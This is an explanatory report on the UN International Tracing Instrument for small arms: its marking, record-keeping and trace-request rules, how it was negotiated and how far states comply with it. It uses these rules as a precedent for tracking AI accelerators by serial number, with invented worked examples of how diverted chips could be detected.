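# Small arms marking and tracing as a precedent for tracking AI chips by serial number

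## What can a serial number show that a total cannot?

Small arms tracing means following a single gun from its maker or importer through later holders to the point where it left lawful possession, using the marks on the gun and the records kept about it. Police use it to learn where a crime gun came from, and investigators in war zones use it to learn who supplied a militia. In December 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted common rules for tracing, the International Tracing Instrument, under which states mark weapons, keep records and answer each other's tracing requests.

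An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The United States has controlled exports of the most capable accelerators since 2022, but officials who enforce such controls, like those who deal with arms, have trouble locating goods once they have crossed a border. One proposal, borrowed from firearms tracing, is for exporters, importers and data centers to record the serial numbers that makers already give accelerators and compare their lists. Governments already exchange information about weapons, mostly as totals, which provides a baseline for judging what serial numbers would add.

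### What an arms register counts

The best-known collection of totals is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly set it up in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, hoping that publishing their arms trade would help states trust each other more and notice a dangerous build-up early. Each year, member states voluntarily report their exports and imports from the previous calendar year in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The UN deemed all of these "indispensable to offensive operations", according to SIPRI (2019), the peace research institute in Stockholm. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 states have reported at least once, and the Register covers around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade.

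Small arms such as rifles and pistols were a late addition to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. In 1997 South Africa and others pressed for a category of light weapons, but other governments doubted that anyone could usefully monitor transfers of them. From 2003 the UN invited states to send figures on small arms as background information. In 2016 it raised their status, so that states "in a position to do so" now report small arms alongside the register's seven categories. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) still calls this a lower-level commitment than reporting on tanks or aircraft.

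In a Register entry, the reporting state gives a category, the other country and the number of items, plus the country of origin and any intermediate stop where these apply. It can add the model in an optional remarks column, but there is no column for identifying a single weapon. The instructions in the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs' *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2001) allow an exporter that ships six missile launchers and 500 missiles to report only "506". Some real entries give about as little detail. Russia reported 12 combat aircraft delivered to Vietnam in 2021 without giving their type, while Belarus identified the four jets it sent to Serbia that year as MiG-29s.

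For small arms, the totals are much larger and harder to interpret. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, added up the units that five large exporters reported for 2019 to 2024. Brazil came first with 3.1 million, ahead of Türkiye with 2.7 million, and Germany came last with 319,000. Brazil's figure rose from 956 in 2019 to 194,861 in 2020, and the totals don't show whether the trade or the counting method changed. The United States ranks fourth by units (with one year missing) but first by money value in customs data. The two rankings can differ because a unit count treats a cheap pistol and an expensive machine gun as equal. Giezendanner and colleagues conclude that such totals help in spotting broad patterns, including flows towards conflict areas, but are too coarse for judging the risk of diversion, the movement of an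 item to a user or place that its authorization does not allow.

Exporters and importers both report their transfers to the Register, so each report should serve as a check on the other, but the two rarely agree. Chalmers and Greene (1997), in *Developing the UN Register*, found that exporters had reported 152 transfers that year, 96 of them to countries that also took part, and that only 40 of the 96 agreed with the importer's report. For exports from the United States, the share that agreed was 18 percent. SIPRI (2015) made the same comparison for 50 transfers between states that had both reported. Five matched exactly, six appeared in both states' reports with different numbers, and 39 appeared in only one.

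Most of this seems to come from confusion rather than smuggling. Chalmers and Greene attribute it to clerical mistakes, different interpretations of the categories and different national rules about when a transfer takes place. The Register's instructions let each state set those rules. If tanks leave port in December and land in January, they count toward the old year if the buyer takes title before loading, and toward the new year if the buyer takes title on arrival. Both governments are supposed to reach the same answer, but each applies its own criteria.

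SIPRI found stranger problems in individual reports. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16 fighters to Egypt in 2013, when it had delivered only eight of the 20 ordered. Britain reported eight Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia in 2014 while the manufacturer reported 11, because the British government reports a yearly average calculated from multi-year licences. Ireland listed six machine guns, imported for testing, in the battle tank category. More detail helps with such problems. The Acronym Institute noted that the sources of many discrepancies with importers became clear when the United States began to name the types of weapon it exported.

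Agreement between two totals is weak evidence too. Chalmers and Greene point out that repeated perfect matches can mean that the two governments agreed on the figures beforehand. An honest entry can also describe a shipment that ends up somewhere else. In its report for 2007, Ukraine listed tanks, artillery and small arms delivered to Kenya. Pirates seized another ship on the same route in 2008, and journalists and arms specialists then worked out that at least some of the weapons had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues stress that Ukraine's public entry was useful because it allowed an open argument in Kenya about what the government had done. But the entry could not show whether the weapons had stayed in Kenya.

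### Following one weapon

Chalmers and Greene already doubted in 1997 that yearly totals were the right kind of openness for most light weapons. The Tracing Instrument deals with individual guns instead. A set of reference cards from the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, divides the work into three "pillars": marking, record-keeping and cooperation.

Marking means putting a lasting identifier on an item to distinguish it from all others. A gun normally carries its maker's name, country of manufacture and serial number on the frame or another structural part. The number alone is not enough, because two makers may have used the same one. Records link these marks to the gun's history. The Survey's sample entry is for a semi-automatic handgun, model TEC-DC9, calibre 9 × 19 mm, made by Intratec in Miami in 1993, serial number 324907. An import record would add the importer, the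 year, and the current and previous owners.

Cooperation is necessary because these records sit with many companies and governments. Suppose police outside the United States find that handgun at the scene of a shooting. They send the record holders a trace request, which is an inquiry about one identified item that has been found. The request gives the gun's marks, type and calibre and, as far as possible, the circumstances of the find. The maker's records identify the first buyer, the first buyer's records identify the next, and so on until someone cannot account for what happened to the gun, which is where the main investigation begins. The Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) treats this exchange between states as the operational core of the Instrument and the part that added most to earlier agreements, although the commitment is political, not legal.

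### From chip to rack

It is less obvious what counts as a single item with accelerators, because they change form several times before use. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies and stacks of fast memory on a small base to make what most people call the chip. Another plant solders this package and its power components to a circuit board to make a module. A server maker puts several modules, often eight, into a server with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Data centers stack servers in racks, and some recent products leave the factory as a complete rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators. Modules, servers and racks generally have their own serial numbers, so an official counting items at a border could record a module with one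 accelerator, a server with eight and a rack with 72 as one item each.

### Ten thousand accelerators

In an invented case, State A licenses the export of 10,000 new accelerators to State B and reports 10,000 exported. On the way, a middleman takes 600 of them out of their boxes, puts older accelerators in their place, and sends the new ones to a buyer who could not have got a licence. The importer counts what arrives, and State B reports 10,000 imported. In a register of totals, the two reports match exactly, whereas most real entries for tanks do not.

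Now suppose that both sides had kept lists of serial numbers. The two lists have 9,400 numbers in common. Another 600 appear only on A's list and 600 only on B's. The totals missed this because of simple arithmetic:

A's total − B's total = (units only on A's list) − (units only on B's list)

Comparing totals gives only the net difference, here 600 − 600 = 0, so it cannot reveal one-for-one substitutions, however many units are swapped. The 600 serial numbers missing from B's list identify the accelerators to look for, and the 600 unexpected ones may lead back to whoever last owned the older units.

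Comparing the two lists only works if someone in State B reads the numbers off the goods. If the importer copies them from the exporter's packing list, all 10,000 will match even if some goods are missing, just as totals will match if two governments agree on their figures in advance. Detecting a diversion that happens after the importer has made its list requires a third list, from the end site (the data center or other facility where the chips are declared to be installed). Comparing numbers alone also will not catch a smuggler who can put the missing numbers on the older units.

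Comparing totals can also suggest smuggling when there was none. Say State A again exports 10,000 accelerators, and all of them go where they should. But 1,500 leave in late December and arrive in January, so State B counts them in the next year's report. Another 400 arrive inside 50 servers, which State B's customs office records as computers. State B's total for the year is therefore 8,100, and anyone comparing it with State A's would see 1,900 missing accelerators and have good reason to suspect smuggling.

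Serial numbers account for the whole gap of 1,900. Of the missing numbers, 1,500 appear on B's list for January, and the other 400 appear when somebody lists the accelerators inside the servers. This requires records that link each server's number to the numbers of the accelerators in it. No unit is then left unmatched on either side. Comparing totals alone would have raised suspicion about this harmless gap, but would have missed the 600 diverted units in the case where the gap was zero.

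### Tracing and reconciliation

The Miami handgun and the 600 accelerators both involved looking up serial numbers, but in different ways. Somebody found the handgun and asked where it had been, which is called tracing. The problem with the accelerators came to light because two lists disagreed, before anybody had found anything. Matching two or more parties' complete lists of items and explaining every item that does not match is called reconciliation.

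Firearms systems can rely on tracing because police seize many guns and owners hand others in. Giezendanner and colleagues cite a UN study that counted at least 550,000 firearms seized in 2016 and 2017, and a trace could start from any of these that still had legible marks. A diverted accelerator is much less likely to be found, because it sits in a locked building and may wear out there without any official ever seeing it. The chip proposal therefore needs reconciliation, and tracing would mostly come afterwards, for instance when one of the 600 missing numbers appears on a unit that a reseller is offering.

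Reconciliation requires far more from record keepers than tracing does. A trace can succeed if the records along that gun's path are good, even if most others in the world are poor, and each company can keep its own books and answer questions about one gun at a time. Matching lists requires complete lists from both sides, covering the same goods and the same period. If the importer in State B had left 2,000 genuine units off its list by mistake, 2,600 of A's numbers would have no match, and nothing in the lists would distinguish the 600 diverted accelerators from the 2,000 that were in the right data center. It is hard to get even one number per category for the Register from both ends of a transfer. When a UN expert group reviewed the Register in mid-2022, only 37 states had submitted their figures for 2021, compared with 124 that took part in 2001.

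## What does the 2005 International Tracing Instrument require?

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), known as the International Tracing Instrument, applies to weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, from pistols to mortars with a calibre under 100 mm (paragraph 4). Each state decides which guns are exempt as antiques, but no gun made after 1899 can qualify.

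The instrument also excludes ammunition, because some governments refused to include it. Ammunition is harder to trace than guns. A cartridge has little room for marks, so most of the useful information is on the box, according to a 2021 briefing by IANSA, an international network that campaigns against gun violence. A maker can give each production batch, or lot, its own number, but if it splits the lot between several buyers, the number alone can't identify which of them received a given cartridge.

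Paragraph 5 of the Instrument defines tracing as following illicit weapons "found or seized on the territory of a State" from their manufacture or import to the point where they became illicit. So a government that only suspects 200 rifles have vanished from a shipment has no right under the Instrument to ask where they are.

Under paragraph 6, a weapon is illicit if any one of five things is true:

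- The law of the country where it turned up treats it as illicit.
- Someone transferred it in breach of a Security Council arms embargo.
- It lacks the marks that the Instrument prescribes.
- Someone made or assembled it without a licence.
- Someone transferred it without a licence.

The government that found the weapon makes this judgement, and the Small Arms Survey points out that the government asked for help cannot challenge it.

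### Marks

States must require makers to put their name, the country of manufacture and a serial number on every gun (paragraph 8a). A state that already uses geometric symbols with a code may keep using them if every other state can tell from the mark where the gun was made. States should encourage makers to add the year, model and calibre, but need not require it.

Governments choose the marking technique, such as stamping, engraving or laser etching, but paragraph 7 requires the mark to be durable and on an exposed surface, where anyone can see and read it without tools. The mark must also be recoverable "as far as technically possible", so that a laboratory has some chance of restoring a number that a criminal has filed off.

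States have to require, "to the extent possible", that imported guns get a second mark showing the importing country and, where possible, the year of import (paragraph 8b). This mark can save investigators a lot of work because they can start with the importer instead of the factory. The UN Firearms Protocol, a treaty, makes import marking compulsory for the states that have joined it. Many governments worried about the cost of making it compulsory in the Instrument too, according to the Small Arms Survey, and the wording is a compromise between compulsory and optional. Museum pieces and guns that enter temporarily for lawful purposes are exempt.

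The rules for governments' own guns are looser. If a state permanently transfers an unmarked weapon from its stocks to civilians, it must add a mark identifying the country (paragraph 8c). Guns that its armed and security forces already held in 2005 must be "duly marked", though not necessarily with a maker, country and serial number (paragraph 8d). The Small Arms Survey considers this a fairly low standard and sees a possible loophole, since the rule covers only weapons that the forces hold "for their own use". Government stocks are a key source of guns for war zones and the illegal market, and nobody can trace an unmarked gun once it has left them.

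States should encourage makers to develop ways to protect marks from removal or alteration (paragraph 8e). When a state finds illicit guns, it must mark and record them or destroy them as soon as possible, and store them securely until then (paragraph 9).

Under paragraph 10, the main mark should go on a part whose destruction would leave the gun permanently unusable, such as the frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle (the housing that holds the moving parts). A criminal then can't throw away the numbered part and keep a working gun. The paragraph also encourages marks on replaceable parts, such as the barrel.

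*Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer gun designs make this rule harder to apply. Many frames are now plastic, and a serial number marked in plastic is easy to erase and hard to restore. Makers therefore usually engrave the number on a metal tag set into the frame, or on an internal metal part that is visible through a window. Prying out the tag is meant to destroy part of the frame, but people have removed tags from some models without critically damaging the gun.

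Modular rifles cause a different problem, because a single gun may carry several numbers that do not match. Their receivers come in two halves, and owners can fit compatible parts from other makers. At a meeting in June 2026, some states proposed that each maker should name one "primary control component" to bear the serial number, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Only that number would create a record in national databases. The states disagreed about how useful marks on the other parts are.

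### Records and requests

A state must ensure that "accurate and comprehensive records" exist for all marked weapons in its territory (paragraph 11). Paragraph 12 calls for keeping them indefinitely if possible, and in any case for at least 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including import and export records. The Firearms Protocol requires only ten years, which many negotiators thought too short for goods that can last for decades. When a company goes out of business, its records must go to the state, in accordance with national law (paragraph 13).

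Only a state can make a trace request, and only about a weapon found within its own jurisdiction (paragraph 16). The state must describe the weapon and the circumstances in which it was found as fully as possible, explain why the weapon is illicit and on what legal grounds, and state how it intends to use the answer (paragraph 17).

The state that receives a trace request must acknowledge it "within a reasonable time", respond promptly and provide all available information relevant to the trace (paragraphs 18 to 20). The instrument sets no deadlines in days or weeks. If the request is incomplete, the receiving state can ask for more details (paragraph 21), but in the Small Arms Survey's reading, it cannot withhold an answer because of the gaps.

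A state that receives a tracing request can delay its answer, give only part of it or refuse if answering would compromise a criminal investigation, if it would violate a law protecting confidential information, if the requesting state cannot guarantee confidentiality, or if national security is at stake (paragraph 22). It must then give its reasons, and the requesting state can ask for clarification (paragraph 23), but there is no further appeal. The Small Arms Survey concludes that paragraph 22 gives any state that wants to avoid answering broad grounds for doing so, although the duty to give reasons makes bad faith easier to spot.

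### One rifle and three governments

Suppose that police in State C search a smuggler's truck in 2026 and find a rifle made in Germany. The case is invented, but the German part of it follows the procedure in the training manual *Marking and Tracing Small Arms and Light Weapons (SALW)* (Ashkenazi, Beeck and Isikozlu, 2007).

An officer writes down the maker's name, the country code DE and the serial number, 418207. The trace can fail even at this stage if a previous holder has ground off the number, or if the officer copies it from a replacement barrel or gets the model wrong. The model is easy to mistake because there are so many. A reference catalogue that the Canadian police maintain listed more than 89,000 types of firearm by 2007. At the June 2026 meeting, some states noted that attaching high-resolution photographs of the marks prevents such errors.

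State C searches its own registers first, because the rifle may have been legal there until recently. It finds no record and presumes that someone smuggled the rifle in, but this may be wrong if its registers are poor. The rifle could have been stolen from a local police armoury that never listed it, and State C would then spend months sending inquiries abroad about a domestic theft.

The rifle has no import mark, so State C has to start with the country of manufacture, Germany, and sends it a request through Interpol. If a UN peacekeeping mission had found the rifle, it could also have asked, but Germany would have had no duty to reply, because the Instrument provides only for requests from states. A country whose government has collapsed may have nobody to send a request.

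In Germany, the Federal Criminal Police Office examines the marks to decide which records to search. The army, the customs service and the police forces keep their own records, but this rifle has no government mark, so the office asks the manufacturer. The company's books show that it sold number 418207 to a dealer in State D in March 2009. The trace works only if that entry has survived for 17 years. The Instrument requires such records to be kept for at least 20 years, but German law in 2007 required makers and dealers to keep them for only ten. If the company had closed and lost its books, the federal export office might still have had the entry, because makers of military weapons send it copies of their records twice a year. In a country without such a backup, the trace would end here. It would also end if Germany refused to answer on one of the four grounds.

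Germany has given State C the dealer's name, and the Instrument does not require Germany to pursue the matter further. State C must send a second request to State D, which may also delay or refuse. With an import mark on the weapon, State C could have gone straight to State D.

State D finds its import record and then the dealer's record of selling the rifle to a private security company in 2013. The company's register still lists the rifle in its store, where somebody last checked it in 2019. The investigators now know where the rifle left lawful possession and that this happened after the 2019 check. Without the dealer's record, they would have learned only that it disappeared somewhere in State D after March 2009.

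### National methods and no common list

The Instrument leaves the methods of marking, record-keeping and tracing to each state, calling each choice a "national prerogative". A government can run a single computer database or leave paper ledgers with every dealer, provided it can answer tracing requests. The Small Arms Survey links this freedom over records to national sovereignty and to constitutional limits in many countries. In Germany, Ashkenazi and colleagues found strict marking laws but no central register, so officials had to piece together a gun's path from several sources. Record-keeping need not take many staff. One German agency's electronic register covered about 20,000 weapons and needed one full-time employee.

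The Instrument creates no international database. Nicolin and colleagues explain that Interpol runs one, called iARMS, in which police in its member countries can record and trace illicit guns. Under the Instrument, the UN circulates the names of national contact points and details of national marking practices (paragraphs 31 and 32), and Interpol can help with a trace if a state asks (paragraph 35). The Small Arms Survey reports that almost no government wanted a new institution, even a modest clearing house for information.

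The Instrument also doesn't require exporters and importers to match their lists. Both countries must keep their records for at least 20 years, so much of the information needed to compare them should exist. But each country's records stay with that country until somebody finds a gun and asks about it. Customs officers don't necessarily compare guns with the paperwork at the border. Ashkenazi and colleagues write that German customs could check only a small portion of goods, and that for arms shipments they usually looked at the shipping documents without checking the quantities and marks against them. Under rules like these, the two states in the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators could both have kept perfect lists and still not discovered the 600 swapped units until one of those units turned up.

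### The same rules for accelerators

An agreement on tracing accelerators that followed the Instrument paragraph by paragraph might contain these rules:

| Paragraph | Subject | Equivalent for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Scope | All accelerators above a set performance level, sold alone or inside a server, but not spare memory or cables |
| 5 | Tracing | Following one accelerator from its maker or importer to the last holder that had permission to have it |
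| 6 | Illicit items | Any accelerator that has gone to a user or place its licence does not allow, or that lacks its number |
| 7 | Quality of marks | A durable number that a customs officer can read without switching the accelerator on |
| 8a | Manufacture | The maker's name, country and a unique serial number on every accelerator |
| 8b | Import | The importer reads each number off the goods and records the country and date |
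| 8c | Government surplus | A public laboratory marks and records any unnumbered accelerators before selling them |
| 8d | State-held items | Government data centers number their accelerators too, possibly in a confidential list |
| 8e | Tampering | Makers develop marks that are hard to remove or copy |
| 9 | Seized items | Customs numbers and records each seized accelerator or destroys it |
| 10 | Marked component | The main number belongs to the processor package, with linked numbers on the module and server |
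| 11–12 | Records | Makers, resellers and data centers record every change of holder and keep the entry until some years after the accelerator is scrapped |
| 13 | Closed companies | A bankrupt reseller or cloud company hands its records to the state |
| 16–17 | Requests | The asking state gives the number, the reason for suspicion and the intended use of the answer |
| 18–21 | Answers | The other state names the next holder and supplies the date and documents |
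| 22–23 | Refusal | A state can withhold trade or security secrets but must give its reasons |

Under paragraph 10, the main number would go on the package, the unit that holds the processor's dies and memory. Destroying the package destroys the accelerator, whereas a technician can replace power components on a module's circuit board or move all eight modules into a new server case. Counting packages also gives the same total whether the accelerators are shipped singly or in racks. Numbers on modules and servers, like the number on a rifle's barrel, would be useful as long as the records link them to the right packages.

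Paragraph 7, however, requires the mark to be visible without tools. In a finished server, the chip package sits under a heat sink or cooling plate, so an inspector would have to take the machine apart to see a mark on it. A label on the outside is easy to read, but a smuggler can move it to another machine, much as people have pried metal tags out of plastic pistols. A number stored electronically in the silicon stays with the processor, but reading it takes power and software, so it would not meet the visibility rule. IANSA described the same rule as an obstacle to newer marking methods for guns, and the chair of the 2021 UN meeting on small arms suggested adding an annex to the Instrument to deal with new technology. A rule for accelerators should probably require an electronic number as the main identifier and a visible number on the module, with records linking the two.

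The rules on requests are harder to adapt. Under the Instrument, the state where a gun turns up starts the trace, and it usually has good reason to, since the gun endangers its own people. A smuggled accelerator may well end up in a country whose laws don't forbid it and whose government is glad to have it, and that government is unlikely to ask where it came from. The exporting state would therefore need the right to make requests too. Since it would have no seized accelerator to ask about, it would need to ask where a particular unit is now, which the Instrument gives no state the right to do.

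## Why is the Instrument not legally binding, and has that mattered?

The International Tracing Instrument is a political commitment, so a government that ignores it does not break international law. Most of the states that took a position in the negotiations wanted a treaty. They gave way on the last night of the talks, mainly because the United States opposed one and UN negotiations on small arms worked by consensus.

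### From a French and Swiss proposal to a late night in June 2005

Specialists knew the common problems with tracing before the talks began. *Enhancing Traceability of Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows*, a briefing Greene wrote ahead of the UN's 2001 conference on small arms, describes governments that were willing in principle to help foreign police but put their own investigations first. Answers could be late and incomplete even in ordinary criminal cases sent through Interpol, and the problem was worse for military weapons found in war zones. Some governments apparently asked manufacturers to leave guns for their armed forces unmarked so that they could add marks later, which meant the guns could be stolen before they were marked. Greene wanted the conference to launch talks on a detailed tracing agreement, "preferably legally binding".

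France and Switzerland, which had started a joint initiative on marking and tracing in early 2000, also wanted the conference to open negotiations. According to the Small Arms Survey, many governments at the conference in July 2001 supported a binding agreement. The conference adopted the Programme of Action, a broad set of political commitments on small arms. On a tracing instrument, it recommended only that the UN study "the feasibility of developing" one, and it didn't say whether the instrument should be binding.

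A group of government experts carried out the study in three meetings between July 2002 and June 2003. They agreed unanimously that an instrument was desirable and feasible, but some would not recommend a treaty, so their report left the legal form to be "determined in the course of negotiations". The General Assembly copied this phrase into the negotiators' mandate in December 2003.

A working group open to all UN members negotiated the Instrument in three two-week sessions, chaired by Anton Thalmann, a Swiss ambassador. The group debated the legal form on the third day, 16 June 2004, and was sharply divided. A day later it closed its remaining meetings to outside organizations, both gun-control campaigners and gun owners' groups. Thalmann wrote three drafts between December 2004 and April 2005, wording them as far as possible to suit either a treaty or a political document. A second debate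 on the form, early in 2005, did not bring the two sides closer.

When the final session opened on 6 June 2005, much of the text was still in dispute. Thalmann asked four delegations to broker compromises: India on the legal form, Belgium on import marking, South Africa on ammunition and Brazil on the definition of small arms. By 16 June only Brazil was near a solution. Thalmann issued a package of compromises that evening, but made no proposal on the legal form because the positions were too far apart.

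On the last day, states again discussed the legal form. Most still wanted a treaty, one said it could not accept a treaty, and a few now suggested leaving the decision to the General Assembly. The talks seemed close to failure when the final meeting opened that afternoon. But the group agreed on most of Thalmann's package before the break, settled import marking, peacekeeping and ammunition during the evening, and late that night accepted by consensus a political text rather than a treaty.

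The declared supporters of a treaty far outnumbered its opponents. Supporters included the European Union and ten associated states, Latin America and the Caribbean, and sub-Saharan Africa. The United States opposed a treaty from the first session to the last, while Egypt, Israel and Japan more hesitantly expressed a preference for a political text at various times. Nobody called a vote, so other opponents may have stayed quiet. According to the Small Arms Survey, the supporters gave in to save what they had gained on marking, records and cooperation, and to preserve the practice of deciding by consensus.

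A United Nations record lists the United States, Israel, Japan and Russia among the sponsors when the text went to the General Assembly that October. Haiti was the only sponsor from Latin America and the Caribbean, perhaps because governments in that region were still unhappy with the result.

### The arguments for each form

Governments that preferred a political text argued that it would take effect as soon as the General Assembly adopted it, whereas a treaty would first need enough states to ratify it. They said a political text would also cover every UN member, including all producers of small arms, while some states would find a treaty hard to ratify. They expected governments to promise less in a treaty, and thought it would be difficult to revise. In their view, precise commitments could work just as well without legal force if governments had the will to carry them out.

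Supporters of a treaty replied that states would not comply with anything weaker. They said some governments needed an international obligation before they could change their own laws and practices. They also worried that a political text would signal that governments did not take small arms very seriously and would set a bad example for other arms control talks. According to the Small Arms Survey, neither side seems to have changed many minds.

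Of these arguments, the prediction about speed has held up well. Dates listed by Giezendanner and colleagues show that binding regional agreements on small arms took three years to enter into force in southern Africa (2001 to 2004) and West Africa (2006 to 2009), and seven in Central Africa (2010 to 2017). The Tracing Instrument applied to every UN member from its adoption on 8 December 2005.

But governments were not ready to apply it that quickly. That autumn, the Small Arms Survey and three partners asked 37 governments in the Americas, Europe and southern Africa how they were preparing, and 30 gave information. Several did not yet know whether their laws met the Instrument's requirements, and many had not chosen a contact point for tracing.

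The prediction that a political text would be easier to revise has held up less well. It may be true in principle, but a UNODA (2026) timeline shows 13 rounds of meetings on small arms since the Instrument's adoption, and none has amended it. Experts at the June 2026 meeting were still discussing its lack of definitions for modular, plastic-framed and 3D-printed weapons. If changes require everyone's agreement, any one government can block them, whether or not the text is a treaty.

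### Comparison with the Firearms Protocol

The UN Firearms Protocol, adopted two months before the Programme of Action, is a binding agreement on the same subject. It took four years to enter into force. More than 120 states have joined, but the United States and Russia have not, and China ratified it only in 2023. For most of its history, therefore, the Protocol has not bound three of the world's largest arms producers, the outcome opponents of a tracing treaty had warned about.

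The Protocol's compulsory import marking is stricter than the Instrument's compromise, but its ten-year minimum for keeping records is weaker. It also covers only barrelled guns that one person can carry, which leaves out shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles, and it exempts many transfers between governments. The rules on records and scope therefore fit the prediction that states would promise less in a treaty, but the rule on import marks does not. The comparison is imperfect because the Protocol came first, and Thalmann preserved its standards in the drafts of the Instrument and tried to build on them.

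The Instrument covers all producers, but not all of them are open about their trade. Giezendanner and colleagues cite a ranking for 2006 to 2017 in which the least transparent major exporters of small arms were North Korea, Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five gave export figures to any public reporting system.

### What governments say they have done

The Instrument requires every state to report on its implementation every two years, usually as part of a report on the Programme of Action. Holtom and Ben Hamo Yeger counted these reports in *Implementing the Programme of Action and International Tracing Instrument* (2018). Only 62 states reported in 2006, the year after the Instrument's adoption. The number rose to 111 in 2008, fell to 76 in 2014 and recovered to 89 in 2016, still fewer than half of the UN's members. Between 2002 and 2017, 27 states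 never reported. Sixteen of them are small island states and five others are among the least developed countries, so lack of staff is a likelier explanation than defiance in most cases. The UN does little to enforce the deadlines. In 2026 reports were due on 15 May, but UNODA kept the online form open afterwards.

Holtom and Ben Hamo Yeger also compiled the answers of 110 states that had reported in enough detail between 2012 and 2017.

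| Measure | States reporting it, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Exporters and importers must keep records | 100 |
| The state marks weapons held by its armed and security forces | 98 |
| There is a national contact point for the Instrument | 94 |
| There are procedures for tracing | 83 |
| Imported small arms must carry an import mark | 78 |
| The state requires proof of delivery when it exports | 42 |

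These figures probably overstate compliance. The UN does not verify the reports, the states that never report may well have done less, and a yes-or-no question doesn't let a state report that a rule applies only in some cases. At least some states also fell short of the Instrument's 20-year minimum for keeping records. Of the 92 that said how long companies must keep them, 37 said indefinitely, and the other 55 gave periods from five to 30 years.

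Still, the answers are evidence that some governments will change their laws without a treaty. Import marking is the Instrument's weakest rule on marks, yet 78 states said they required it, including nine that had not said so in their previous reports. Some of these states presumably acted because of the Firearms Protocol or a regional treaty, but the reports do not show which ones.

Proof of delivery is a certificate confirming that weapons have reached the intended user. The Instrument has no provision for it, but it is the nearest thing in these reports to reconciliation. It is much less common than record-keeping. Fifty-six states said that when they import weapons, they would let the exporting state physically check them at the point of delivery.

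### What happens when states trace

The most direct test of the Instrument would be how many trace requests states send each other, how many get an answer and how long the answers take. There seems to be no worldwide data on any of these. Giezendanner and colleagues found that several UN bodies ask governments for similar information on illicit weapons, but that nobody combines it into one usable dataset.

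The closest substitute is UN development indicator 16.4.2, which measures the share of seized, found or surrendered weapons for which the authorities have established the illicit origin or the circumstances in which the weapon became illicit. A UN analysis of data from 14 states put this share at 28 percent. The sample is small, and the share can change because police seize different guns or governments report better. It also doesn't show why the authorities didn't establish this for the other 72 percent. The police may never have requested a trace, the marks may have been missing, or a foreign government may have refused to answer, and only the last has much to do with the Instrument's legal force.

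In war zones, independent investigators and the UN panels of experts that monitor arms embargoes do much of the tracing. Giezendanner and colleagues report that 11 of the 14 current UN sanctions regimes have a body that monitors an arms embargo, but only seven of these have a dedicated arms expert. The Instrument does not entitle the panels to answers to their tracing requests, although the Security Council could order states to help them. The panels' work has helped show that diversion and trafficking "routinely undermine" the Council's embargoes. These embargoes are legally binding on every UN member, so legal force has not been enough to secure compliance with them.

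Investigators also have to deal with erased serial numbers, a problem that has little to do with whether the Instrument is legally binding. At the June 2026 meeting, Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons found in conflicts, presented findings on erased marks and their recovery, according to Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026).

### The later meetings

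States agreed in 2005 to review the "future development" of the Instrument, which the Small Arms Survey reads as potentially including making some or all of it legally binding. They have mostly renewed their existing promises instead. In a draft outcome document from the 2012 review conference (United Nations, 2012), governments resolved "to redouble their efforts" on tracing by 2018 and to mark imported weapons "where possible". They also undertook to set up national contact points, which the Instrument had already required for seven years. The draft listed limited resources as a significant obstacle.

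The fourth review conference, in June 2024, nearly ended without agreement. *Pushback to Pushback* (Bjertén, 2024) describes objections to wording on ammunition, diversion and gender that lasted into the final moments, and calls the decision "consensus-ish". The planned outcome, in a draft report by the United Nations (2024), included tracing measures for 2024 to 2030. States also created a technical expert group on new weapon designs and the tracing problems they cause, a step UNODA calls a landmark agreement.

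Consensus broke down at the next meeting, in June 2026. Pax Christi International counted roughly 140 states there and described most of the week as constructive, until Iran and the United States objected to the final document. Many of the objections, such as those to language on gender, had little to do with tracing. But according to the United Nations transcript, Iran also complained that the text did not properly reaffirm the "voluntary nature" of the measures. The United States asked for a vote on a paragraph about building countries' capacity, arguing that states should manage their commitments without continuing help from donors.

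Both countries wanted separate votes on individual paragraphs, but the meeting rejected this by 94 votes to three, with 24 abstentions. It then adopted the whole document by 128 votes to one, with one abstention. So a large majority can now outvote a lone objector on a meeting's final document. The expert group still has to agree by consensus on its recommendations, which are due by 2030.

### What a treaty might have changed

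The best evidence that the legal form mattered comes from southern Africa. When the Small Arms Survey and its partners asked about preparations in 2005, officials there said they were committed to the Instrument, but they were busier with their region's binding firearms protocol, which had come into force a year earlier. In several cases they were reviewing their laws on the protocol's timetable, and the Survey saw a risk that the Instrument would take second place. The inquiry was small and took place just before the Instrument took effect, but it supports the argument that busy ministries give more attention to a treaty than to a political text.

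A binding duty might also have produced more national reports, though not necessarily more information. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 legally requires its members to report their arms transfers every year. Giezendanner and colleagues write that 31 percent of the reports in 2024 were closed to the public, and that 16 members have filed only closed ones.

The lack of a treaty is a less convincing explanation for the weak rule on import marking. Governments that worried about the cost of a compulsory rule would have objected to one in a treaty too, probably more strongly, so a tracing treaty adopted by consensus might well have contained the same compromise. Supporters could have insisted on a compulsory rule, but then some reluctant governments would have stayed out, as the United States and Russia have stayed out of the Protocol.

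Other failures occur because states lack capacity. In the reports that Holtom and Ben Hamo Yeger studied, 40 states asked for help with record-keeping and 37 with tracing procedures. The largest share of requests came from Africa and the Americas, where most governments had wanted a treaty. A treaty could have helped these countries if it had obliged richer states to pay. The Instrument only recommends such help, and the US position in 2026 suggests that a duty to provide it would have met strong resistance.

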